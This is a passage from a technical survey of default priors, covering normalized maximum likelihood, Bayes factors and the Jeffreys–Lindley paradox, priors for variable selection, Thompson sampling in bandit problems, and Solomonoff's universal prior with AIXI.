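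Grünwald and Roos recommend a constant v when C is finite and there is no clear prior knowledge or preference. When C is infinite, they suggest setting aside the first few observations and using their likelihood as v. The guarantee then covers only the later data, and the result can depend on which observations came first. They accept that luckiness often contains a subjective element. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) likewise points out that a model's complexity, when measured by its excess, varies with the user's choice of v. A designer can therefore steer the result by choosing the luckiness function, much as by choosing a prior.

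### Dependence on the amount of data

NML also requires the learner to know in advance how much data it will get, because C is a sum over all data sets of that size. If a coin's first toss lands heads, NML gives the next head a probability of 0.80 when the plan is for two tosses and 0.78 when it is for ten. Jeffreys's prior gives 0.75 in both cases. A learner using NML that decided to extend its experiment would have to change its forecast without new evidence, as can also happen under Jeffreys's rule when the stopping plan changes.

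Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki (2013), in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*, conjecture that for a large class of models no method that ignores the sample size can reach the optimum for every sequence, even in the limit. They prove this under a slightly stricter definition of the optimum. They also show that a simple prior whose parameters depend on the sample size reaches it for any fixed number of categories. One must therefore choose between a prior that stays the same and one that is optimal in the worst case. For a coin, keeping Jeffreys's prior adds only half a bit to the worst-case regret, which seems acceptable for an agent that does not know how long it will run.

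An agent often chooses what to observe, such as which drug to test next. Standard NML handles such choices only if the agent knows all of them in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) describes sequential and contextual versions that allow each choice to depend on earlier results. NML is also hard to compute, and *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code-Length on Riemannian Data Spaces* (2025) describes C as generally intractable.

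### Whether this is a prior under another name

Besides offering a new way to choose priors, Rissanen thought that statistics should avoid "the false assumption that the observed data actually were generated by a distribution" (quoted by Grünwald). On his view, a model is a language for describing regularities in the data, and noise is whatever the model cannot compress, though it is always possible that another model could compress it.

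Peter Grünwald, whose book *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007) is the standard account of the field, describes his own views as somewhat milder. He treats the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He thinks a good method should find the true distribution if the model contains it, but he regards this as a check on the method, not its purpose. In their 2019 review, Grünwald and Roos apply the same reasoning to luckiness. A user may favour a regression with few variables, hoping it will predict well from little data, while being almost certain that many more variables matter. A Bayesian who gave that regression a high prior probability would be saying that it is likely to be true, or at least that acting as if it were true would give the best predictions.

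Bayesians can reply that this is a prior under another name. Every code corresponds to a probability distribution, and in the example of the normal mean, the luckiness function exp(−θ²/2) gives exactly the same code as a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For exponential families, NML with luckiness v becomes indistinguishable in large samples from a Bayesian code with a prior proportional to v(θ)√|I(θ)|, if that prior is proper. *Theory as data compression* (2026), which uses NML to compare theories, makes the same connection for constant v. Chris Wallace's minimum message length principle, ten years older than Rissanen's, is an openly Bayesian version of the method. It uses two-part codes that minimise the expected length under a subjective prior, and it often gives similar results.

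The reply is not quite right for small samples, because some NML distributions do not correspond to any prior. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (Barron, Roos and Watanabe, 2014) gives an example with three possible outcomes and three hypotheses, which assign the outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The maximised likelihood of each outcome is 1/2, so NML gives each a probability of 1/3. But every hypothesis gives the second outcome a probability of at least 3/7, and so does any average of them. To reproduce NML, a prior would need weights of −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. The best prior without negative weights puts all its weight on the third hypothesis and has a worst-case excess of 0.81 bits, compared with 0.58 for NML.

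The difference in interpretation matters to a scientist who knows her models are wrong, because she can use a model as a code without believing it. It matters less for an artificial agent, which acts on the resulting probabilities whether its designer calls them beliefs or code lengths.

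## Default probabilities for competing models

A learner that is unsure which model is right needs a prior probability for each model as well as a prior for the parameters inside it. Default priors that work well for estimating a parameter can fail badly when comparing models, because the influence of a reasonable prior on an estimate fades as data accumulate, but the odds between two models depend on the priors for their parameters however much data arrives. Statisticians have found workable conventions for the parameter priors, but a September 2026 comparison of eight default priors for the models themselves produced no general recommendation.

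### The Bayes factor

Suppose the mean μ of some quantity is exactly zero under model M₀ and unknown under model M₁. For data x, Bayes' theorem gives

P(M₀ | x) / P(M₁ | x) = [ P(x | M₀) / P(x | M₁) ] × [ P(M₀) / P(M₁) ]

The ratio P(x | M₀) / P(x | M₁) is the Bayes factor, B₀₁. P(x | M₁) is the average likelihood over all values of μ, weighted by the prior. A very wide prior gives most of its weight to values that fit the data badly, which lowers this average and favours M₀.

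Suppose 100 observations with variance 1 have a mean of 0.196. That is 1.96 standard errors from zero, just enough for a conventional significance test to reject M₀ at the 5% level. If the prior for μ under M₁ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ, then

B₀₁ = √(1 + nτ²) × exp( −½z² × nτ² / (1 + nτ²) )

where n is the number of observations and z is the distance of their mean from zero in standard errors. With equal prior probabilities for the two models, the results are:

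| τ | Estimate of μ under M₁ | Odds for M₀ | Probability of M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.196 | 14.7 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 146.5 | 0.99 |

Making the prior on μ 100 times as wide barely changes the estimate of μ, but it multiplies the odds for M₀ by almost 100. More data does not remove this effect, because in any large sample the odds for M₀ are roughly proportional to the prior's width. If μ is really 0.1, the learner will eventually reject M₀ anyway, but each tenfold widening delays the rejection by roughly 500 observations.

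An improper prior is worse still. If the prior for μ is a constant density c over the whole number line, c cancels when the learner estimates μ but not in the Bayes factor. In the example, c = 1 gives odds of 0.58 for M₀ and c = 1/100 gives odds of 58, and neither constant is more correct than the other. Improper priors are safer for a parameter that both models share, such as an unknown variance, because the same constant then appears in both averages.

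Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, points out that an analyst can "prove" any null hypothesis by choosing a vague enough prior under the alternative. A designer can easily steer a model comparison in the same way, and this is hard to spot because a vague prior looks like a modest choice.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The Bayes factor above depends on n and τ only through nτ². A million observations with τ = 1 therefore give the same odds for M₀, 146.5, as 100 observations with τ = 100, if the mean is again 1.96 standard errors from zero. The significance test still rejects M₀, but the Bayesian learner gives it a probability of 99%. Lindley drew attention to this conflict in 1957. Lovric calculates that, with τ = 1, a result at the 5% level leaves M₀ with a probability of 95% once there are 16,816 observations.

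Statisticians disagree about what the term "Jeffreys-Lindley paradox" covers. Lovric uses it only for the effect of more data and calls the effect of a wider prior Bartlett's anomaly, which Bartlett described in the same year as Lindley's paper. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) also treats the paradox as a warning about using improper priors in tests.

According to *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021), Jeffreys had derived the conflict by 1935 and regarded it as a consequence of any sensible measure of evidence. The million observations have a mean of only 0.00196. If μ has a prior standard deviation of 1, it has about a 0.16% chance of lying within 0.002 of zero, so such a small mean is very surprising under M₁ but ordinary under M₀. This argument is good when somebody expects effects of about 1. It is weaker for a default prior with τ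 = 100, because nobody expected effects that large and their absence is no evidence for M₀.

Lovric would replace the exact hypothesis μ = 0 with an interval, such as μ within 0.1 of zero. A scientist can choose its width by asking which effects are too small to matter. This helps if a single prior covers all values of μ. In the example with 100 observations, the posterior probability of that interval is 0.17 for all three values of τ. But if the learner first gives the interval a probability of 1/2 and then spreads the other half over a wide range, τ matters as much as before. Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox can arise without an exact hypothesis, provided the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's.

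### Jeffreys's Cauchy prior and later repairs

Jeffreys did not use his general rule for the parameter being tested. Kass and Wasserman report that for a normal mean he chose a Cauchy prior, which is proper, scaled by the standard deviation of the observations. He argued that if all the observations were identical and nonzero, a learner should be certain that the mean is not zero. This requires a prior with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance, and he considered the Cauchy the simplest such prior.

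The odds for M₀ in the example are 1.9 with a Cauchy prior of scale 1 and 3.7 with one twice as wide. Because the odds depend on the width, Jeffreys fixed it by convention. His convention is reasonable for many scientific effects, but it makes the prior for μ depend on the instrument's precision. If a laboratory buys an instrument ten times as precise, the prior becomes ten times narrower, although buying it provides no information about μ.

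Later methods use the data to set the prior's width. *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues, 2018) describes the intrinsic Bayes factor, which uses a few observations to turn an improper prior into a proper one and compares the models on the rest. The analyst repeats this for every choice of those observations and averages the results. The fractional Bayes factor instead uses a fraction of the information in the whole sample, and the improper prior's arbitrary constant cancels. In the example, a fraction of 1/100 gives odds of 1.5 for M₀, but a fraction of 1/10 gives 0.56, which favours M₁.

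Another repair is to raise the prior probability of M₁ as its parameter prior widens. If the prior odds for M₁ are τ to 1, the posterior odds for M₀ stay near 1.5 in every row of the table. But with these odds, the learner must start out 99% sure of M₁ when τ = 100, merely because its prior for μ is vague.

Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012) acknowledged in *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection* that no criterion for such priors had become dominant, and instead derived a prior for linear regression from a list of criteria. Consonni and colleagues count seven criteria and report that this prior satisfies them all. However, it cannot handle models with more variables than observations, which are common in genetics.

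### Testing many variables

After priors for the parameters are agreed, the learner still has to divide probability among the models. The standard test case is variable selection, where each of k candidate variables is either in or out of the model, so there are 2ᵏ models. For many years the usual default gave them all the same probability.

Giving every subset of variables equal probability is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each variable. For a million genes that might affect a disease, the expected number of active genes is 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so the prior gives about 95% probability to between 499,000 and 501,000 active genes. It has the same fault as equal probabilities for all patterns of black and white ravens. A learner who finds that thousands of genes have no effect still gives the next gene a probability of one half of being active.

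The error matters because more useless variables will look useful by chance as the list of candidates grows. Statisticians call this the multiplicity problem. Adding candidates doesn't change the Bayes factor between two given models, so Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, conclude that any correction must come from the models' prior probabilities. They simulated data with 10 real effects and between 1 and 90 useless variables. When all models had equal prior probability, the number of useless variables that the analysis judged more likely than not to matter rose from 0 to 10 as more were added.

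Jeffreys's alternative gives each model size, from 0 to k variables, a probability of 1/(k + 1), and divides it equally among the models of that size. This is equivalent to assuming that every variable has the same unknown chance of being active, with a uniform prior on that chance. Each variable still has a prior probability of 1/2 of being active, but a learner that finds many inactive variables can now infer that active ones are rare. The empty model is k times as probable a priori as any given one-variable model, so the ratio is 30 with 30 candidate variables and 60 with 60.

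In the simulation, this prior never let through more than one useless variable, but it also missed real ones. As the number of useless variables increased from 1 to 90, the posterior probability of one moderate real effect fell from 89% to 5%.

### The 2026 comparison

Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, criticize Jeffreys's alternative for a different reason. It gives the full model as much prior probability as the empty one. In a study of childhood obesity with 47 variables and 591 observations, each of these two models has a prior probability of 1/48, while the 16 trillion models with 23 variables share a total of 1/48. The full model had the highest posterior probability, even though only 16 of the 47 variables had a posterior inclusion probability above 1/2.

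One paper compares eight priors, including six intended to give less weight to large models. Two of its criteria concern parsimony. Weak parsimony requires that the total probability of all models of a given size never rises with size. Strong parsimony requires that no individual model is more probable than a smaller one.

| Prior | How it divides probability | Weak parsimony | Strong parsimony | Prior probability of each of 200 variables | Variables in the top model for obesity |
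|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally among models | No | Yes | 0.50 | 15 |
| Jeffreys | Equally among sizes | Yes | No | 0.50 | 47 |
| Harmonic | Size d in proportion to 1/(d + 1) | Yes | No | 0.17 | 47 |
| Beta(1, 2) | Falls in a straight line with size | Yes | No | 0.33 | 12 |
| Hierarchical beta | Averages over steeper and flatter beta priors | Yes | No | 0.22 | 12 |
| Half-p | Like Jeffreys, but each variable's chance is at most about 1/2 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 12 |
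| Half-k | Like Jeffreys up to half the variables, then equally among models | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 12 |
| Casella–Moreno–Girón | Concentrates on a few variables | Yes | No | 0.01 | 8 |

Every prior except the uniform one corrects for multiplicity, but the other criteria conflict. The authors initially thought that an objective prior should give each variable a probability of 1/2, which makes the expected model size half the number of variables. Weak parsimony requires that larger sizes never get more total probability than smaller ones, and under that condition the expected size can reach half only if all sizes are equally probable. Jeffreys's prior is therefore the only one that meets both requirements, but it is also one of the two that give the full model the highest probability.

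Strong parsimony would prevent that result, but it would also make the full model the least probable of all 2⁴⁷ models, and so give it a prior probability of at most one in 140 trillion. A learner with such a prior would need overwhelming evidence to accept that everything on the list matters.

It is also unclear whether a variable's prior probability should shrink towards zero as the list of candidate variables grows, as it does under the harmonic and Casella–Moreno–Girón priors. Berger and colleagues think it should if the added variables are junk, but not if there is a serious scientific case for each. A formula that depends only on the length of the list gives the same prior probability in both cases.

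They reject the uniform, Jeffreys and Casella–Moreno–Girón priors, and could not find a prior to recommend for general use. Users who want strong parsimony, meaning few active variables, should choose the half-p prior. Those who want to keep large models under consideration should choose the harmonic prior if each variable's probability should fall as the number of candidate variables grows. Otherwise, they should choose the Beta(1, 2) or hierarchical beta prior.

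The advice is not entirely consistent with the evidence, since the harmonic prior also ranked the full model first in the obesity study. The objection to this result was that it contradicted scientific beliefs about obesity, so those beliefs helped decide which default was acceptable. The choice matters less to a learner that does not have to pick a single model, because all the candidates except the uniform and Casella–Moreno–Girón priors gave similar posterior probabilities for individual variables.

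### Changing the list of candidates

Whoever chooses the candidate variables can influence the result without changing the formula. Suppose there is only one candidate variable, and someone enters it ten times under different names. Of the 1,024 possible models, 1,023 contain it, so equal model probabilities make it 99.9% likely to matter before any data are seen. Jeffreys's alternative makes it 91% likely. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) finds that, with equal model probabilities, enough duplicates ensure that a variable gets into the model. Someone who wants a real cause overlooked can instead add irrelevant variables, as the fall from 89% to 5% in Scott and Berger's simulation suggests.

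Dilution priors counter duplication by giving a group of similar models a fixed share of the probability. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) does this by first grouping strongly correlated variables. In economics, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes priors that are uniform over theories instead of over models. Someone must then decide what counts as one theory, which is the same problem as in the example of life around Sirius. The same review reports that, on one data set, a uniform prior and two priors designed for related variables gave about equally accurate predictions but led to very different conclusions about which variables mattered.

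A learner that only needs predictions can avoid the problem by stacking, which chooses weights for the models according to how well their combination predicts. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) notes that stacking does not depend on the models' prior probabilities and that duplicate models do not affect it. But the weights are not probabilities that the models are true, and an agent cannot calculate them until it has data.

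### An agent with many world models

An agent that learns how its environment works faces the same choice on a larger scale. One common kind of world model is a causal graph, in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2017) shows that if all graphs are equally probable and there are many variables, each possible link has a probability of about 1/2. An agent using this prior for 100 variables would therefore expect about 2,475 direct links among the 4,950 pairs.

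*Joint Causal Structure and Cluster Discovery Using Variational Inference* (2026) counters this with a prior proportional to exp(−λ × number of links). If the order of the variables is fixed and links can be present or absent independently, each link has a prior probability of 1/(1 + e^λ). Setting λ = 3 reduces the expected number of links among 100 variables to about 235. But the designer chooses λ, and so decides how connected the agent initially expects the world to be. Weighting hypotheses by program length, as the universal prior does, also favours simple worlds, but the designer must then choose a programming language instead of λ.

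An agent can also change its list of hypotheses by inventing new ones. Under Jeffreys's alternative, if it has 30 possible causes of some event and thinks of 30 more, its prior odds for any single cause against no cause fall by half, even though it has observed nothing new.

How sparse a prior should be depends partly on which mistakes matter most. An agent that expects few causal links will waste little time on false leads, but it will also presume that an untried action has few side effects. If it expects many links, it will check more carefully and act more slowly. Either way, data will eventually correct the agent about the links it tests, but its prior affects which links those are.

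## Default priors in a simple agent: the bandit problem

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the one it chose, so its beliefs affect which data it gets. If each arm has one unknown parameter, Jeffreys's prior performs as well in the long run as any method can. If payoffs follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, both Jeffreys's prior and the reference prior can do badly on average, while a cruder flat prior does well.

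### Regret and Thompson sampling

An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best option. If option i pays Δᵢ less than the best one on average, and the agent chooses it Nᵢ(T) times in T rounds, then

Regret(T) = Σ Δᵢ Nᵢ(T)

Suppose a doctor has two treatments, which succeed 70% and 50% of the time, but does not know which is which. Each patient who gets the worse treatment adds 0.2 to the regret. Some regret is unavoidable, because the doctor has to try the worse treatment often enough to rule out that it is the better one. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any method that does reasonably well on all problems of this kind must, in the long run, choose a worse option at least

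log T / KL(i, best)

times on average. KL(i, best) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the payoff distributions of option i and the best option, which is 0.087 for the two treatments. The formula gives 79 patients on the worse treatment out of the first 1,000, and 158 out of the first million. The number keeps growing because a wrong conclusion costs more when more patients are still to come.

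Many bandit agents use Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. In each round, the agent draws an average payoff for each option from that option's posterior and takes the option with the highest draw. The probability that it chooses an option therefore equals the posterior probability that the option is best. In a trial of two treatments, if one has succeeded once and the other is untried, the next patient gets the untried one with probability 0.30 under Jeffreys's prior and 0.33 under the uniform prior.

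Some guarantees for Thompson sampling assume that the prior is correct. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, show that if nature draws the options independently from the agent's prior, Thompson sampling chooses a wrong option at most twice as often, on average, as the best possible method. An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, study options whose average payoffs depend on d unknown coefficients with a normal prior. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

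σd√T + dr√V

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, r limits the size of the options' features, and V is the total prior variance. A prior 100 times as wide makes the second term 100 times larger but hardly affects the part that grows with time. Zhu and colleagues also give a lower bound which indicates that this initial cost is unavoidable.

Neither result helps to choose a default prior, since both average over worlds drawn from whatever prior the agent has. A wide prior, for instance, does worse partly because it describes worlds with larger payoffs. It is also impossible to draw worlds from an improper prior. A default prior needs a guarantee that holds for each fixed set of options, and the Lai–Robbins bound provides a standard for such a guarantee. A method is asymptotically optimal if its expected regret matches the bound as T grows.

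### One unknown parameter

*Thompson Sampling for 1-Dimensional Exponential Family Bandits* (Korda, Kaufmann and Munos, 2013) proves that Thompson sampling with Jeffreys's prior is asymptotically optimal for a large class of one-parameter models, including coin flips, Poisson counts and normal payoffs with known variance. When the prior is improper, the agent first tries each option once to get a proper posterior.

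Their proof requires the prior to give enough weight to values close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jeffreys's prior does this because it gives about the same weight to every range of values that the data can barely distinguish, wherever the truth lies.

The uniform prior is also asymptotically optimal for coins, as Kaufmann, Korda and Munos had already proved in 2012. Korda and colleagues regard the prior as a tool, much as de Heide and Grünwald do. Jeffreys's prior is also useful when the aim is to identify the best option rather than to earn rewards along the way. In *Thompson Exploration with Best Challenger Rule in Best Arm Identification*, Lee, Honda and Sugiyama (2023) use Thompson sampling with Jeffreys's prior to decide what to explore. Their method is asymptotically optimal when there are two options.

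### Normal payoffs with unknown variance

Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, studied payoffs with unknown mean μ and variance σ². The minimum number of times an agent must try a worse option is then about

log T / ( ½ log(1 + Δ²/σ²) )

If the option is one standard deviation worse than the best, this is 2.9 log T, compared with 2 log T when the variance is known.

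One family of priors for μ and σ² consists of those proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α). Setting α = 1/2 gives Jeffreys's prior, and α = 0 gives the reference prior. A prior that is flat in μ and σ has α = −1/2, and one that is flat in μ and σ² has α = −1. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal for every α below 0.

For the other priors, they analysed an easier problem in which the agent already knows everything about the worse of two options. The reference prior still misses the bound, at least when the known option's payoffs vary little. The unavoidable regret is then close to zero, but the agent's regret stays above a fixed multiple of log T. With Jeffreys's prior, the expected regret grows at least as fast as a power of T. Their proof implies that this power is at least 1/2 if the agent starts by trying each option twice. Over a million rounds, the square root of T is 1,000 and log T is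 about 14.

### Low payoffs that are close together

If the best option's first few payoffs are low and close together, the agent concludes that the option is bad and that its payoffs vary little, so it has no reason to try the option again. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (2026) describes the same problem for a related group of methods, which may try an underestimated best option too rarely to correct the estimate.

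Suppose option B always pays 0, and the agent knows this. Option A is better, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, but its first four payoffs are −1.1, −1.0, −1.0 and −0.9. The posterior for A's mean is a t-distribution centred at −1. After n payoffs it has n + 2α − 1 degrees of freedom, and fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The agent tries A again only when it draws a value above 0:

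| Prior for μ and σ | Degrees of freedom | Chance of trying A in a given round | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys's, 1/σ² | 4 | 0.0000046 | 215,000 |
| Reference, 1/σ | 3 | 0.000075 | 13,400 |
| Flat in σ | 2 | 0.0012 | 800 |

One ordinary payoff from A would largely correct the mistake, but the agent can get one only by trying A again. If a fifth payoff were 0.5, the chance of trying A again under Jeffreys's prior would rise to about 1 in 40.

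Only about one run in a million starts with four payoffs from A that are at least this low on average and this close together. To see why such rare runs can dominate the expected regret, let S be the sum of the squared deviations of the four payoffs from their mean, which is 0.02 here. A value of S that is 100 times smaller is about 1,000 times less likely, but the wait that follows it is longer:

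- Under Jeffreys's prior, the wait is about 10,000 times longer. More extreme samples therefore contribute more to the expected regret, and only the number of rounds limits the total, so the regret grows as a power of T.
- Under the reference prior, the wait is about 1,000 times longer, which exactly offsets the rarity. Each hundredfold range of S contributes about the same amount, and the number of ranges that matter grows with log T.
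- Under the prior that is flat in σ, the wait is only about 100 times longer. The contributions shrink as the samples become more extreme, and their total is finite.

### How much the rare runs matter

With the two standard priors, Thompson sampling has high expected regret because an enormous loss occurs with a small probability. It performs well otherwise, so Honda and Takemura are careful not to call the priors bad. Someone who runs a single trial with 1,000 patients could reasonably ignore an event that happens once in a million trials, but a company that runs the same agent millions of times could not reasonably ignore it.

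Other methods also have very large regret on rare occasions. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that for many one-parameter models, the regret of any asymptotically optimal method exceeds x with probability roughly 1/x. The most likely cause is again that the best option does badly in its first few trials. Jeffreys's prior makes large regret more likely when the variance is unknown. With two initial trials of each option, the reasoning about S above implies that the probability of regret above x falls only as 1/√x.

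The average can therefore be a poor guide to what usually happens. *Thompson sampling* (2026) finds that in some generalised versions of the method, the typical number of times an agent chooses a worse option differs drastically from the expected number. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, argue that the rare failures deserve separate attention, because in a clinical trial one could mean giving many patients the worse treatment. They extend the analysis to payoffs that do not follow a one-parameter model, and derive exactly how fast the probability of a large regret falls when payoffs have finitely many possible values.

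An agent can reduce the risk of large regret by exploring more. Fan and Glynn show that, for methods that choose the option with the highest plausible payoff, doubling the exploration lowers the probability of a regret above x from about 1/x to about 1/x². Assuming a known variance to avoid the problem is risky, however. They show that if a method of this kind is designed for normal payoffs and the best option's variance is larger than assumed, the expected regret can again grow as a power of T, and the power can be close to 1.

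There is also evidence that the prior often matters little. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (January 2026) reports experiments with several interacting agents in which varying the mean of a normal prior, and its standard deviation by a factor of ten, barely changed how regret grew. This is reassuring for anyone choosing among moderate, proper priors, but it is weak evidence about improper priors for an unknown variance, where the harm comes from runs that a small set of experiments would probably miss.

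### Flat in which parameter?

Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models*, show why the success of flat priors with normal payoffs does not justify using them everywhere. They considered payoffs spread uniformly over an interval with unknown midpoint μ and width σ, and priors proportional to 1/σᵏ. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal when k is below 1, which includes the prior that is flat in μ and σ. It loses this optimality when k is 1 or more, which includes the reference prior (k = 1), which is flat in μ and log σ, and the prior they label Jeffreys's (k = 2). For k above 1, the expected regret over T rounds can grow at least as fast as T to the power (k − 1)/k.

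But if a designer describes the spread of the payoffs by 1/σ instead of σ, the flat prior becomes proportional to 1/σ², the same as Jeffreys's, and fails. For normal payoffs, mathematicians often use the parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). A prior flat in those is proportional to 1/σ⁵, which is even worse. This is the cube factory problem again, except that the choice of parameter now affects how much the agent earns.

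A flat prior on the usual parameters can also fail. In *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits*, Lee, Honda and colleagues (2023) studied payoffs with a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. The distribution has a minimum value κ and a shape parameter a, and a smaller a makes large payoffs more common. The reference prior, 1/(κa), does not attain the lower bound on regret in some problems, and Jeffreys's prior, 1/κ, can lead to regret that grows at least as fast as √T. Priors that favor small a more strongly, such as 1/(κa²), are asymptotically optimal. Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama report that a prior flat in both κ and a is not asymptotically optimal.

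In all three models, the successful priors make the agent less likely to dismiss an option that looks bad. No single formula for the prior does this in every model.

### Truncating the posterior

Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama instead keep an invariant prior and prevent the posterior from becoming too narrow early on. For normal payoffs, the agent calculates S as before but replaces it with 1 whenever it is smaller than 1. In the example with options A and B, this cuts the average wait under Jeffreys's prior from 215,000 rounds to about 124. As the agent collects more payoffs, S grows and the agent no longer needs to replace it.

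With this change, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal under both Jeffreys's prior and the reference prior, for normal and uniform payoffs. A similar limit on the estimated shape parameter works for Pareto payoffs. Lee, Honda and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs with four Pareto options and found that this truncation noticeably narrowed the range containing the central 99% of regrets under Jeffreys's prior. It did not change that range under a prior that was already cautious enough. In the simulations, the untruncated reference prior did about as well on average as the cautious prior, although it provably can miss the bound.

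Truncation has its own weakness, because the threshold of 1 depends on the units. In units one tenth as large, the payoffs in the example would be −11, −10, −10 and −9, and S would be 2. The agent would then make no correction and would again wait 215,000 rounds on average. The method is asymptotically optimal in either unit, but its protection in the early rounds depends on the designer knowing roughly how much payoffs vary, which is the kind of prior information a default prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

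The truncated distribution is also no longer a posterior, as Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama acknowledge. An agent could report its beliefs using the reference posterior and choose its actions using the truncated distribution.

### Good for inference, bad for action

For normal data, the reference prior's 95% intervals for the mean are the same as the standard t-intervals and contain the true mean exactly 95% of the time. With four observations, the 95% intervals contain it 90% of the time under Jeffreys's prior and 99% of the time under the prior that is flat in σ. A statistician should therefore choose the reference prior for accurate intervals, but an agent should use the flat prior for low expected regret, even though it overstates the uncertainty.

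The difference arises because an agent's mistakes affect the data it collects later. An agent that overestimates an option tries it and discovers the mistake, but one that underestimates an option stops collecting the data that would reveal the mistake. Overstating uncertainty leads the agent to try bad options some extra times, but protects it from abandoning a good one. Measuring how often intervals are right does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake or account for how long either lasts.

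The bandit results still do not single out one prior. Every α below 0 is asymptotically optimal for normal payoffs, but more cautious priors require more initial trials. In Honda and Takemura's version, the agent must first try each option four times if the prior is flat in σ and five times if it is flat in σ². With 100 options, that is 400 or 500 rounds before it can start to choose. Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on how long the agent will run and how much its designer minds a rare disaster.

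An agent that gives up on options quickly is also easy to manipulate. None of the priors for normal payoffs depends on the units, so payoffs of −0.11, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.09 from option A would have the same effect as payoffs ten times as large. A competitor who could influence only A's first four payoffs would need only to make them slightly negative and nearly equal. Without truncation, the agent would then avoid A for an average of about 215,000 rounds under Jeffreys's prior and about 800 under the prior flat in σ.

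## The universal prior and the agent AIXI

The default priors discussed so far all require someone to choose a model or a list of possibilities first. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every hypothesis that a computer can represent, with more weight on those with shorter programs. A learner that predicts with this universal prior will eventually succeed, whichever programming language we use to measure the programs, but an agent that uses it to choose actions may not. A change of language amounting to about 7 bits can make AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, follow almost any policy its designer likes.

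### Solomonoff's prior

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, which is the universal computer or programming language that runs it. Suppose a reference machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and prints another. Solomonoff's prior gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum is over all programs that make the machine print an output beginning with x. A program counts only up to the last bit that the machine has to read before x is complete. M(x) is therefore the chance that the output begins with x if we feed the machine random coin tosses.

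Suppose we have seen ten 0s. If a program that prints 0s forever is 20 bits long, and one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever is 35 bits long, the first has 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight of the second.

Some programs in the sum contain a statistical model and use the rest of their input as random numbers, instead of printing a fixed sequence, as Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. For example, a program that copies its input to its output behaves like a fair coin. The universal prior therefore includes simpler learners as special cases. If a 300-bit program can forecast coin tosses with Jeffreys's prior, the universal prior's code for any sequence of tosses is at most 300 bits longer than the code from Jeffreys's prior. This guarantees a code of at most about 9,120 bits for 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, but for 700 heads in 1,000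 tosses the limit is about 1,187 bits, which is more than the 1,000 bits needed to record each toss with one bit.

Troiani and Murfet prove a version of this for a large class of models with continuous parameters. For each model they construct a single program that gives data of any length a probability within a factor of about 5 of the model's Bayesian average. In a regular model with k parameters, the universal prior's excess code length therefore grows no faster than (k/2) log n, the rate we saw for Jeffreys's prior. Describing the model adds a constant.

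### The bound on prediction errors

Suppose a program of length ℓ generates the data, and the learner always predicts whichever next bit M makes more probable. Whenever the learner is wrong, the true bit has at most half the remaining probability, so M(x) falls by at least half. But M(x) never falls below 2^(−ℓ), because the true program always contributes that much to the sum. The learner therefore makes at most ℓ errors, however long the sequence is.

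We cannot tell from the bound when the errors will happen. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the learner's confidence in the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

For random data, Leike gives a bound on the extra errors that also depends on how many errors are unavoidable. Suppose a 100-bit program describes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In a million tosses, someone who knows this bias makes about 300,000 errors, and a learner using the universal prior makes at most about 13,000 more. In 1,000 tosses, the bound allows about 550 extra errors, which guarantees nothing, because even a learner that always guessed tails would make only about 400 extra errors.

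### Changing the reference machine

According to the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This constant is the length of a translator, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs.

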